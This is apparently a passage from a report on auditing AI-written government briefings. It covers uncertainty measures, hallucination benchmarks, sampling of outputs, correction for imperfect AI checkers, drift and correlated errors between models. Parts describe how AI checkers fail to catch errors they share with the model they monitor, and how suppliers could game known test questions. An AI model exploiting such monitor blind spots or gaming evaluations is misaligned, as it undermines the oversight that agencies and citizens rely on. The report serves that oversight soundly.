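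Token probabilities come from the model's calculation itself. If a model writes "bills fell by 15%" after giving "15" a probability of 0.55 and "12" a probability of 0.30, it was much less certain than the sentence sounds. But a model also splits probability between different wordings of the same fact, such as "homes" and "households", so a low probability may only reflect a choice of words. Training can distort the probabilities too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but much less closely after the later stage that made it a useful assistant. Some suppliers also withhold these probabilities, along with other model internals.

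Semantic entropy gets around the problem of wording by comparing meanings. The operator turns a claim into a question, asks it perhaps ten times with some randomness, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With pₖ as the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the question is how many homes an insulation scheme reached. Seven of ten answers give 20,000 in various words, two give 12,000 and one gives 35,000, so the entropy is H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed.

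*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) tested how well this method picks out wrong answers. Given one wrong and one right answer, it rated the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignores meaning and 50% for guessing. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. In the heating case, the assistant took the old eligibility rule from a real document, so it might well repeat that rule ten times out of ten, which would give an entropy of 0.

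Conformal methods take a confidence score from any of these sources and use past results to decide how high it must be. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the idea to text. An operator could use it as follows:

1. Experts check every claim in 99 past briefings.
2. For each briefing, the operator notes the highest confidence score that any false claim received, or zero if it had no false claims.
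3. The operator sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold.
4. In each new briefing, it removes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

If the new briefing resembles the old ones, it has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee. For *n* past briefings and an accepted failure rate α, the threshold's position in the sorted list is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores raise the threshold, which may remove most of the briefing's sound claims too. Mohri and Hashimoto obtained guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the text.

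The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the sample, which is hard for a government to ensure. It no longer holds if the supplier updates the model or a flood leads to questions unlike any in the sample. It also covers only the average across all briefings, so a system could meet it while being reliable on transport and poor on welfare. The experiments on all four methods used models that suppliers have since replaced.

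### When a system should decline to answer

Abstention means declining to answer. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs *k*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if:

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

Many tests of AI models count only correct answers. That makes *k* zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that such tests encourage models to guess. Their own test, run at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, sets *k* at 1 in its overall score, so a guess raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. Telling a pensioner the wrong rule for a heating grant might be nine times as bad as telling them to phone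 the office, in which case the assistant should answer only if it is at least 90% sure.

The original test had 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. Models get no documents or search tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test's "hallucination rate" leaves out the correct answers:

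hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The current leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they fail to give the right one. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

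A hallucination rate of 59% applies only to the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that answered 70 of 100 questions correctly would give about 18 wrong answers (30 × 0.59). Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, and its published results imply a hallucination rate close to Astra's. The table below shows the calculated results for three models on 100 questions.

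| Model and effort setting | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The best model for an agency depends on *k*, the harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a correct one does. Fable is well ahead when *k* is 1, but Argon overtakes it when *k* exceeds 3.1 (where 79 − 12*k* = 48 − 2*k*), despite answering 31 fewer questions correctly. A ministry could reasonably use Fable to brainstorm policy options and Argon to answer the public's questions about benefits.

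The rate also depends on the questions and settings. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for the older GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) then announced a new edition of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. By late October, Argon's rate was 4% and Astra's was 50%. Argon's fall probably has more to do with the questions than with the model, since an error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, so an agency that changes the effort setting may also change how often its assistant guesses.

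Suppliers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can look very different from independent ones. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Neither figure can measure the same thing as the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported later that month. Requiring "a hallucination rate below 5%" in a procurement contract is therefore close to meaningless unless the contract also names the test, its edition and the effort setting.

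### Questions the documents can't answer

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without help. Government assistants usually search a department's files first, and the danger there is that the files lack the answer and the model supplies one anyway. GovTech, the Singapore agency behind Litmus and Sentinel, has released an open-source tool called KnowOrNot that tests for this. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, describe how it works:

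1. A language model breaks the source documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each.
2. The software drops questions that closely resemble each other, so that no remaining fact can answer another fact's question.
3. For each question, the software removes the fact that answers it and asks the application to respond using the others.
4. A second model judges whether the application declined to answer.

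Since the answer is always missing, the application should always decline to answer. This makes the test easy to run on any department's files, because nobody has to write an answer key. People still need to label a sample of responses to confirm that the judging model detects refusals.

Foo and colleagues tried it on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pensions, health insurance and driving rules. They used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the rates are dated, but the differences between set-ups are still instructive. With a basic instruction and no documents, the model declined to answer only 1.8% of the time. Given the five most relevant items from the remaining files, it declined 40.2% of the time, and a stricter instruction to rely only on those items raised this to 60.7%. Giving it all the remaining files under the same strict instruction lowered the figure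 to 49.2%. An agency can therefore change how often its assistant makes up an answer by rewriting an instruction or retrieving less text, without changing the model.

When the model did answer, only a third of its answers were fully or partly correct, even in the best set-up. The team also tested whether another model with web search could catch the bad answers without seeing the correct ones. It passed 59% of the answers that were mostly wrong, but 98.7% of those it flagged were bad. An operator could therefore act on such a checker's flags with some confidence, but an answer it passed could still be wrong.

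As with Litmus, an application that refused every question would get a perfect score, so the operator should rerun the questions with the missing facts restored and count how many the application answers correctly.

The method also has a gap that matters for the heating briefing. The briefing's files held both last year's and this year's eligibility rules, and questions about the two would look so similar that the software would probably drop one of them. The test would then never include cases where a document answers the question but is out of date. To add such cases by hand, an operator could remove the new rules, leave the old ones in, and check whether the assistant warns that they apply to last winter.

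GovTech has promoted the tool beyond its own teams. Foo and Khoo presented it at a meetup of more than 90 practitioners from the public and private sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Beyond the Hype*. It is unclear how many agencies run it routinely.

### Official words for likelihood

Ministers rarely read percentages, and a word like "likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. Long before language models, intelligence agencies dealt with this by giving such words fixed meanings. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set a scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

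| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

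The American ranges meet, but the British ones have gaps between them, so an estimate of 78% is "likely" on the American scale and has no term on the British one. A model trained on text from both countries, and on millions of documents that follow neither scale, will not use one scale consistently unless the application's instructions specify which one, and even then the operator has to check that the model follows it.

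The American directive also separates how likely something is from how good the evidence is. "Likely" describes the event, while "high confidence" describes the sources and reasoning behind the judgement, and under the directive analysts should not put both in the same sentence. A briefing on heating grants could read, "Take-up will probably rise. Our confidence in this is low because only two months of data exist." Models often combine the two, as in "we are highly confident that take-up will likely rise", which leaves the reader unsure how much to believe.

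An audit layer could apply such a scale to model text in two stages. Before release, a program can find every forecast and uncertain judgement and flag any that expresses likelihood in words outside the scale. It should flag "could" and "may" because they are compatible with almost any outcome, so a system that used them everywhere would almost never be wrong. The program can also flag a forecast that uses "likely" on page one but "will" in the summary, or one stated more firmly than in its source. It should print the range beside the word, as in "very likely (80–95%)", for readers who don't know the scale.

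The later stage tests whether the wording matches how often the claims turn out to be true. Suppose an assistant has called 200 claims "very likely" and 130 of them turned out to be true. That is 65%, which is in the range for "likely". The agency could then instruct the model to use the weaker word for claims of this kind, or have the layer substitute it, and check again after the next 200. Wide ranges make this test fairly easy to pass. An assistant whose "very likely" claims come true 81% of the time would pass even if it had assigned those claims a probability of 95%, so the operator should store the underlying percentage whenever there is one.

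### Why confidence needs a track record

No one can verify a stated probability from a single output. If an assistant gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the estimate may still have been right, because three in ten such forecasts should fail. A reviewer can object that a 95% figure has no evidence behind it, but cannot show that the correct figure was 60%.

Ten outcomes are weak evidence of whether a system is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated system that states ten independent claims at 90% confidence will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. If it states a hundred such claims, it will almost never get 70 or fewer right. The number of claims an operator needs depends on how small a gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy it wants to detect.

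The operator therefore has to store each claim with its stated confidence and model version, and check it when the outcome is known. One of the heating briefing's two forecasts might be that 60,000 households will claim the grant, which the department can check in the spring. The other might be that hospital admissions will rise if the grant ends, which nobody can check if the minister extends it. Many of the forecasts that matter most to ministers cannot be checked because they describe what would happen under a policy the government then decides against.

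Other outcomes go unrecorded because nobody checks them. If officials check only disputed claims, the record will make the assistant look worse than it is. The operator can avoid this by deciding at release which claims to follow up and when. It also has to watch for obvious claims, such as "it is almost certain that January will be colder than July", which improve the assistant's Brier score without informing the minister. Comparisons between systems should therefore use the same set of claims.

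A new model has almost no track record. The operator could test it on questions whose outcomes are already known, but the model may have trained on news reports of those events, which would make it look far better at forecasting than it is. A fair test uses only questions whose outcomes came after the model's training data ended, and there will be few of those for a model released last month.

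## Sampling outputs and measuring the error rate

Building a track record means checking claims, and a model can write claims much faster than people can check them. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of AI work and 404 minutes to do the task themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates from these figures that reviewing every output limits the speed-up from AI to 3.6 times, even if the model never makes a mistake.

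Short outputs take much less time to check. The UK government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into themes. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed its work on 87,738 responses, taking a median of 19 seconds per response. Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. At 19 seconds per response, they could check about 4,200 in that time, so they probably checked only a sample.

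### A staffing example

Every number in this table is an assumption about an imaginary large department.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 2,000 |
| Claims per output | 40, as in the heating briefing |
| Time to check a claim | 6 minutes |
| Reviewers available | 10 |
| Checking time per reviewer | 5 hours (300 minutes) a day |
| Working days per month | 20 |

The workload follows from these:

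claims per day = 2,000 × 40 = 80,000

reviewers needed to check them all = 80,000 × 6 ÷ 300 = 1,600

claims that ten reviewers can check = 10 × 300 ÷ 6 = 500 a day

The department has ten reviewers and would need 1,600 to review everything, though that estimate depends heavily on the time per check. At Consult's 19 seconds per claim, it would need about 85 reviewers, and at GDPval's 109 minutes per output, about 727. In all three cases, ten reviewers can only check a sample.

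### What financial auditors do

Auditors faced this problem long before AI. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American standard on audit sampling, allows some uncertainty because examining every transaction usually costs too much for the risk it removes. The FRC, the British regulator, explains in its *Thematic review* that auditors can examine all items, pick specific ones or take a sample. Under the American standard, they individually examine any item for which relying on a sample would be unacceptably risky. For an audit layer, a draft decision to stop someone's benefits might be such an item.

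Some other auditing rules would also suit an audit layer. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard, requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection. If an auditor cannot examine a selected item, perhaps because the paperwork is lost, and cannot test it another way, the auditor must count it as an error. An operator that adopted this rule would count a claim as faulty if its source had disappeared, which would give agencies a reason to keep their sources.

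The PCAOB also warns that auditors cannot find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, sampling an operator's log cannot find AI text that was never logged.

### How many checks are enough

The number of checks *n* needed to estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e*, at 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point:

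n = 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The ten reviewers could do this in four days. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many checks, about 7,300, while a margin of two points takes only 457. The formula does not depend on the total number of claims, so a department ten times as large would need the same 1,825 checks. For a big government, sampling takes far less work than full review.

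If reviewers find no errors at all, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Finding no errors in 300 checks supports an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. Finding one error would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Lijo uses this bound to work out when a worker can safely stop checking. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it, and 600 to deal with the consequences of one that gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts are faulty. To show the rate is below this, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

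### Sampling more where the stakes are high

An operator will want to check a larger share of the outputs that could do serious harm. This is fine as long as it corrects for the difference afterwards. Suppose 10% of claims are high-stakes, and reviewers check 900 of these and 900 of the rest. They find 72 faults in the first group (8%) and 36 in the second (4%). Pooling the results gives 108 ÷ 1,800 = 6%, which is too high because half of the sample came from a tenth of the claims. The operator should weight each group by its share of all claims:

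error rate = 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.4%

The XRB standard likewise has auditors project errors for each group separately before combining them. It also describes value-weighted selection, in which auditors draw individual dollars at random and examine the invoices that contain them, so larger invoices are more likely to be chosen. An operator could weight outputs the same way by the amount of money each affects, but it would have to record each output's chance of selection to correct for it later.

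### Why 40 claims in one briefing are not 40 independent checks

The formula for *n* assumes that one error says nothing about the next. Claims in the same briefing often share a source, so if the model used last year's eligibility rules, several claims may be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

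Here *b* is the number of claims checked per briefing, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same briefing. If ρ is 0.1 and reviewers check all 40 claims in each briefing, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. They would need about 8,940 claims, from 224 briefings, to match the precision of 1,825 independent claims. If they check five claims per briefing, the design effect falls to 1.4, and 2,555 claims from 511 briefings are enough.

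Spreading the checks over more briefings is usually better because errors within a briefing are correlated, although each new briefing takes time to understand. An operator that ignores this correlation will report a margin of error that is too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, avoids this by resampling whole papers when it calculates its margins of error.

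### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Software can check all 80,000 claims a day, but the share it flags is not the error rate. Sensitivity is another name for the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, so:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

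The earlier example of 1,000 claims had a checker with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which flagged 9.25% of them:

true rate = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 5%

Reporting the flagged rate as the error rate would have made errors seem nearly twice as common as they were. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

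The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how good the checker is. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that flags claims at random has a J of 0. As J shrinks, the formula magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. The table below shows what happens if the true error rate is 5% but the operator's figure for specificity is two points too low or too high.

| Checker | J | Estimate if specificity is 2 points too low | Estimate if it is 2 points too high |
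|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 0.85 | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Hobbs and Hinson's three models (77.2%, 81.9%) | 0.59 | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| Weak checker (60%, 60%) | 0.20 | −5.6% | 13.6% |

The weak checker can produce a negative estimate of the error rate, which is impossible for a real error rate. Even for the best checker in the table, measuring specificity to within two points requires human verdicts on about 457 sound claims. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J², so the variance for the weak checker is about 18 times that for the best one, before allowing for other differences.

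### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human checks and uses the machine's verdicts to make them more precise. Reviewers check a random sample of claims, and the machine checks those claims and all the others. The estimate is:

error rate = h + λ × (M − m)

Here *h* is the share of the sample that people found faulty, *m* is the share of that sample that the machine flagged, and *M* is the share of all the other claims that it flagged. The weight λ sets how much the machine's flags count.

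Suppose the machine flags 9.25% of a month's 1.6 million claims. Reviewers check 1,000 at random and find 52 faulty (5.2%), while the machine flags 95 of the same 1,000 (9.5%). The sample has a slightly higher share of flagged claims than the whole month, and probably of faulty ones too, so the formula lowers the reviewers' figure. With λ at 0.48, the estimate is 5.2% + 0.48 × (9.25% − 9.5%) ≈ 5.1%.

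*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the machine is biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for the main methods. The table below uses these formulas to show how many human checks the department needs for a margin of one point, if the true error rate is 5% and the claims are independent. The "corrected flag rate" row assumes that the operator estimates sensitivity and specificity from the same human checks.

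| Method | Good checker (90%, 95%) | Weak checker (60%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| Corrected flag rate | about 2,650 | about 270,000 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | about 1,950 | about 10,450 |
| PPI with the best λ | about 1,080 | about 1,810 |

With the best λ, a good checker reduces the human work by about 40%, while a weak one saves almost nothing but does no harm. The other two methods are worse than ignoring the checker. Correcting the flag rate makes more sense if the operator already knows the checker's error rates from a larger test of similar claims.

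A machine judge can easily be weak. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better, though that question is more subjective than whether a source supports a claim.

Most versions of PPI also assume a fixed sampling plan, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). If reviewers use what they have just found to choose which claims to check next, the operator needs a newer version that allows for this.

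All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct. In the Consult evaluation, two people who reviewed the same response chose identical themes only 65% of the time. A single reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged 73% of the time, but reviewers saw its choices before making their own, which may have increased agreement. An operator should therefore hide the machine's verdict from reviewers when measuring errors, and have two people check some of the claims.

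### When an estimate goes out of date

An error rate describes the system that produced the sampled outputs. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, suppliers change a model's weights and instructions after release, and agencies change the documents it searches, so the system an inspector examined may differ from the one running a week later.

An update can also change how well the checker works. Fiedler had a model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's, but on maths questions the values were 0.64 and 0.67. Suppose an update leaves the department's true error rate at 5% but lowers the checker's specificity from 95% to 92%, perhaps because the new model words things differently. The flagged rate rises to 12.1%. An operator that still uses the old specificity will report an error rate of 8.4%, a mistake it could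 detect by collecting new human verdicts.

Contracts and laws may require suppliers to announce updates, but the operator should also watch for unannounced changes, known as drift. The quickest signal is the flagged rate. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 6%, the share of claims flagged by the good checker rises from 9.25% to 10.1%. With 80,000 claims a day, chance alone moves the flagged rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.2 if errors cluster within briefings, so the change would show up within a day. However, a new topic or a change in the checker could also raise the flagged rate, and the rate can't be used to detect faults that the checker always misses.

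Human checks are slower but can establish what happened. If reviewers check 500 outputs a day and 5% are faulty, they should find about 125 faults in a five-day week. An operator that investigates whenever the weekly count exceeds 157, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely raise a false alarm if the checks are independent. It would almost certainly notice a rise to 8% within a week, but would probably take several weeks to notice a rise to 6%. Rerunning a fixed set of test questions can help with diagnosis, because changes in the answers cannot be due to changes in what officials ask.

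### Right once or right every time

A random sample of live outputs usually contains each question once, so it can't show whether the system would answer the same way again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four variants. The team ran each prompt six times and estimated how often a model would get all four variants in a family right on four tries each, or 16 out of 16.

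| Model and effort setting | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (xhigh) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers to a prompt had to be right. If Astra's errors were independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would mean getting all 16 right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does better because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, such consistent failures accounted for about half of the shortfall, and variation between runs accounted for the rest.

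Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so their results are not error rates for government work. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 right 83% to 97% of the time.

The method would still be useful to an operator. Two pensioners in the same situation should get the same answer about the heating grant, even if one asks "am I eligible?" and the other asks "can I get help with my bills?" Among the 12 best models, most families with a failure had only one faulty variant, so testing a single wording would usually have missed it. The correlation between failures in the same family was 0.09 to 0.20, close to the 0.1 assumed above for claims in a briefing. Claims that share a source could well be more strongly correlated, though.

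A score can also go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 right 49.7% of the time, 24 percentage points less often than its successor. The study dropped Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and begun sending its requests to a newer model.

### When people know what will be checked

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private so that developers could not tune models to them. A supplier that recognised an operator's test questions could also improve its results by spending more computing on them. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, got all 16 answers right 80.5% of the time at high effort and 63.1% at low effort.

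Officials can also have an incentive to report low error rates. The US Department of Agriculture used to pay bonuses to states that reported low or improving error rates in food benefits, based on reviews the states did themselves. In a 2017 settlement, described in the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, Wisconsin admitted that it had followed a consultant's advice to give error cases extra scrutiny in order to overturn or drop them. It had discouraged some beneficiaries from cooperating, which gave it grounds to drop their cases, and had asked others leading questions. Wisconsin received bonuses for 2009, 2010 and 2011 that it was not entitled to.

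Wisconsin's SNAP error rate was 7.38% in the year before it hired consultants whose pay depended on the state winning a bonus, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*. Virginia paid more than $7 million in a similar settlement. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, suspended its annual error-rate reports after identifying concerns in 2014.

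Random selection would not have prevented this manipulation, which came after the state had selected the cases. An operator should therefore keep agencies and suppliers away from the verdicts, and reviewers should examine claims that seem sound as closely as those that seem faulty. The auditors' rule of counting any item that cannot be examined as an error would also have removed most of the benefit of dropping cases.

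Random selection helps against people who tidy up only the outputs they expect someone to check. The operator should draw the sample after each output is in the log and the outside witness has its hash, so that nobody can improve a selected briefing unnoticed. If each output has a one-in-20 chance of selection, an official who lets 20 careless briefings through has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of having at least one selected. Even outputs with the lowest risk rating need some chance of selection.

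An operator can estimate how many real faults reviewers miss by planting known ones. Suppose it adds 100 known faults to the claims that reviewers see, and they catch 80 of these along with 40 real ones. If real faults are equally hard to spot, there were about 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50 of them, and reviewers missed about ten. With 100 planted faults, the true catch rate could be from about 71% to 87%, so the number of real faults could be between 46 and 56. Planted faults that are too obvious will make reviewers look better than they are, so the operator should copy real mistakes, such as an outdated eligibility rule. It also has to remove every planted fault before release.

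Planting errors may matter more as models improve, because reviewers who expect few errors may stop looking for them. Lijo had an AI reviewer check the figures in briefs, nine per brief, against company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of the real one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment used one AI model and no human reviewers, but an agency that advertises its assistant's low error rate could likewise lead its own staff to check less.

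## How independent the checker is from the model it checks

Planted errors can also make a checking program look better than it is. In real work, the checker has to catch the assistant's own errors, and if it is built on a similar model, it may be prone to the same ones. In the heating case, the assistant found both sets of eligibility rules and used last year's. If the old wording appears on thousands of web pages and the new wording on a handful, two models trained on those pages may both default to the old rule. The assistant and the checker may also search the same index. If the new rules are missing from it, neither will detect the change, even if different companies built the two systems.

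### The chance that both models miss an error

Suppose a department's files contain 1,000 traps like the outdated rule. The assistant falls for 100 of them. A checker, tested separately on the same traps, also falls for 100. The number of errors that get past both depends on how much these two groups of 100 overlap:

Pr[both miss] = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

Here pA and pB are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With both miss rates at 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

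| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Of the assistant's 100 errors, the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.44 | about 5% | about 50 |
| 1 | 10% | none |

Researchers have measured correlations close to 0.44 between models from different companies. At that level, a checker that catches 90% of unrelated planted errors would catch only about half of the assistant's own errors.

If the two miss rates differ, the share of cases that both miss cannot exceed the lower rate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both would be wrong together 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% if their errors overlapped completely. Published accuracy scores cannot show where in this tenfold range a pair falls.

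An operator can measure the correlation only on claims whose truth it already knows. Suppose reviewers have identified 100 faulty claims, two checkers each miss 10 of them, and 5 of those misses are shared. The correlation between their misses is then ρ = (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.44. But with only 100 faulty claims, the true joint miss rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

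Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. The effective number of independent checkers in a panel of *n* is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand checkers are worth no more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to deciding whether a source supports a claim. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes.

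The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so being "wrong" may only mean disagreeing with most people. But the panel was still worth just 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. By the same measure, ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets. That comparison favours people because their majority view defines the correct answer, so they can hardly all be wrong together. Suppliers have since replaced most of the models, so an operator should apply the formula to the correlation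 it measures in its own panel.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

A checker bought from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

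Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve. A government that buys the two best models may therefore get less diversity than it expects, although those models will also make fewer errors.

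Kohli's results suggest that choosing a checker from a different model family adds only a little independence. Pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

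Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation among 15 open-weight models, but it had little practical effect. Under one of their methods, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

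They also describe a way to find some shared errors without any human verdicts. The operator asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both accept "pensioners qualify automatically" and "pensioners do not qualify automatically", they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the team found 30% to 78% of the shared errors this way, depending on the dataset. The method cannot find cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

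Testing models in pairs is not enough to show how often a larger panel will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. No voting scheme could have solved those 17 problems, because none of the models gave a correct answer.

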